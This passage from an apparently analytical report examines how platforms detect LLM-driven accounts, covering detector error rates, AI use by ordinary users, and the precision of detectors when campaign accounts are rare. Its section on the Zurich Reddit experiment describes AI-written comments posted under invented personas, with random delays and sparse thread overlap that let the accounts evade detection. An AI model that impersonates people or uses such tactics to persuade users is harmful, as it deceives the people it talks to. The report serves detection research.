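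The 0.99 on fox8 is probably too optimistic for current campaigns because those bots were relatively easy to spot, as Trokhymovych and colleagues note. The result is also better evidence that the classifier detects LLM-written text than that it detects automated accounts. The Reddit users in the training data wrote before October 2018, so the classifier had no examples of ordinary people using chatbots. Someone who drafts every post with ChatGPT might well get the same score as a bot.

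False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an older OpenAI detector on nearly 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9 per cent of posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5 per cent of posts by other users. The gap is small, and a model may have written some of the flagged posts.

### How much ordinary users write with AI

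Machine-written text would be good evidence of an LLM-driven account if hardly anyone else posted it. On Reddit, that condition roughly held until 2024. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) ran Fast-DetectGPT on comments in 51 large communities from 2022 to 2024 and counted only those the detector rated at least 99 per cent likely to be machine-written.

| Community | Highest monthly share of machine-written comments | Month |
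|---|---|---|
| r/teenagers | 8.5% | February 2023 |
| r/malefashionadvice | 7.7% | July 2023 |
| r/askscience | 6.3% | July 2023 |
| r/funny | 3.1% | May 2023 |
| r/politics | 1.3% | September 2023 |

The strict cut-off should keep false alarms low, but it also misses machine-written comments. La Cava and colleagues also excluded comments under 250 tokens, leaving about 9 million of the 38 million they had collected. Their figures therefore describe long comments, and the figures for short ones could be higher or lower.

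A low estimate of AI-generated text may reflect only the detector's false positives. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), a detector flagged about 1.3 per cent of Reddit posts from January to November 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Its false positive rate on Reddit was 1.7 per cent, so all the flagged posts could have been human-written. The flagged share then rose but remained lower than on Medium and Quora. The true share may have been higher, because the detector had an AUC of only 0.60 on the imitated users of Trokhymovych and colleagues, though that test was multilingual and the detector had trained only on English.

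Other studies also suggest limited use of LLMs on social media. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that questions on Reddit still looked human-written. After ChatGPT's release, machine-written comments fell by 5.7 per cent in communities where people seek information, relative to other communities. That comparison would not show an equal rise across all communities. *Beyond speculation* (2025) examined fact-checked posts in several languages and found a smaller share of machine-written text on X than on the other platforms it covered.

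*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, using two detectors and correcting for the detectors' errors. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Web pages are not social media posts, but growth this fast makes Reddit figures from 2024 a poor guide to the end of 2026.

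Dawkins and colleagues note that AI helps people write clearly in a language they do not know well. Those users are especially hard to distinguish from foreign operators, who use the same tools for the same reason.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community of 3.8 million members who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Some accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. After an outcry over the lack of consent, the researchers decided not to publish their results. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the comments, so outsiders now have text from known LLM-driven accounts that were active among real users.

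Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of these comments, from 33 accounts. The Zurich team had used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had changed people's minds. For each post, the system generated 16 possible replies, had a model pick the best and published it after a random delay. The researchers also said they had checked every comment by hand, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

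The archive methods would have found little evidence. The comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so at most 17 threads contained more than one of them, and a search for accounts active in the same threads would have found almost no links. Each account posted about 46 comments in four months, a normal pace for a person. The random delay also prevented the quick replies that might have suggested automation.

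The text was more distinctive. The median comment had 226 words, long enough to give text detectors a reasonable chance of classifying it correctly, and half the comments had between 200 and 256. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 93 per cent of the comments disagreed with or corrected the other person and 75 per cent appealed to outside sources. Human counter-arguments in the community relied less on such sources and more on experience. But ordinary users who ask ChatGPT to argue their case might post comments with the same traits.

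The community's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers contacted them on 17 March 2025, and they told members on 26 April. Users had given each account a reported 6 to 12 "deltas", the community's mark for a changed opinion. This suggests that many people took the comments seriously, but it does not show whether others privately suspected a bot.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit did not know about the experiment either. But it had already removed all but 13 of the accounts, according to the moderators' announcement, which survives as AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). The released data contains 33 accounts, so Reddit had apparently removed about 20. In Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the company's chief legal officer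 says it detected "many of these fake accounts" but does not explain how. Reddit may have recognised machine-written text, or found technical links between the accounts that readers could not see.

### What happens when campaign accounts are rare

Suppose 1,000 of a platform's one million accounts belong to a campaign, and a detector catches 800 of them. Its precision then depends on how many of the other 999,000 accounts it wrongly flags.

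| False positive rate | Ordinary accounts flagged | Campaign accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2,997 | 800 | 21% |
| 16.6% | 165,834 | 800 | 0.5% |

The two rates come from Antonakaki and Ioannidis's Telegram test, one for loud campaigns and the other for quiet campaigns written in each channel's own style. They apply to channels about two wars and only illustrate the calculation. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.08 per cent for half the flagged accounts to belong to the campaign.

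Even a detector that never misjudges whether a text is machine-written is a poor way to find campaign accounts, because ordinary users post AI-written text too. Suppose 1,000 accounts in a million belong to a campaign, and all of them post machine-written text, as do 5 per cent of ordinary accounts. A perfect detector would flag the 1,000 campaign accounts and 49,950 ordinary ones, so only about 2 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign.

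A second test can raise precision considerably. Suppose the platform applies one to the accounts in the first row of the table, and the test keeps 90 per cent of the campaign accounts but only 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. That leaves 720 campaign accounts and about 150 ordinary ones, for a precision of 83 per cent. But this assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two different text comparisons may both wrongly flag a channel because it relays agency news. A check of login records is more likely to clear the channel, because those records do not depend on what it posts.

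### Evidence beyond the posts

Most of this evidence is private, and different organisations hold different parts of it.

| Evidence | Who can see it | Question it helps to answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login addresses and devices | The platform, and investigators with legal powers | Coordination | Operators can use proxy servers and separate devices |
| How each post reached the site | The platform | Software | An AI agent can use the ordinary app |
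| Country shown on an X profile | Anyone | None directly, but it can contradict a claimed identity | People travel and use virtual private networks |
| Prompts and the model's answers | The AI company | Authorship, and sometimes the operator's plans | No company has them if the model runs on the operator's computers |
| Checks that a user is human | The checking service, which tells the platform the result | Software | A person can pass and then let software take over |

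A country label can expose someone who claims to be in Texas but posts from abroad, but it cannot show whether the account belongs to a troll farm or an LLM-driven network. After the Zurich experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, proposed having outside companies confirm that users are human without giving Reddit their names, according to 9to5Mac. This would make it harder to open thousands of accounts automatically, but it would not separate the two kinds of account either. Troll farm employees would pass the check, and an operator could buy accounts from people who had passed, much as IntelEye bought its 10,000 accounts.

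Platforms and AI companies can answer more of the questions together than alone, as OpenAI and Meta did with the International Burke Institute. If an operator fine-tunes an open model and runs it privately, the platform can still look for technical links between the accounts. But it would have to rely on text detectors to find out whether a model wrote the posts, and off-the-shelf detectors did little better than guessing on text from models that Dawkins and colleagues had fine-tuned.
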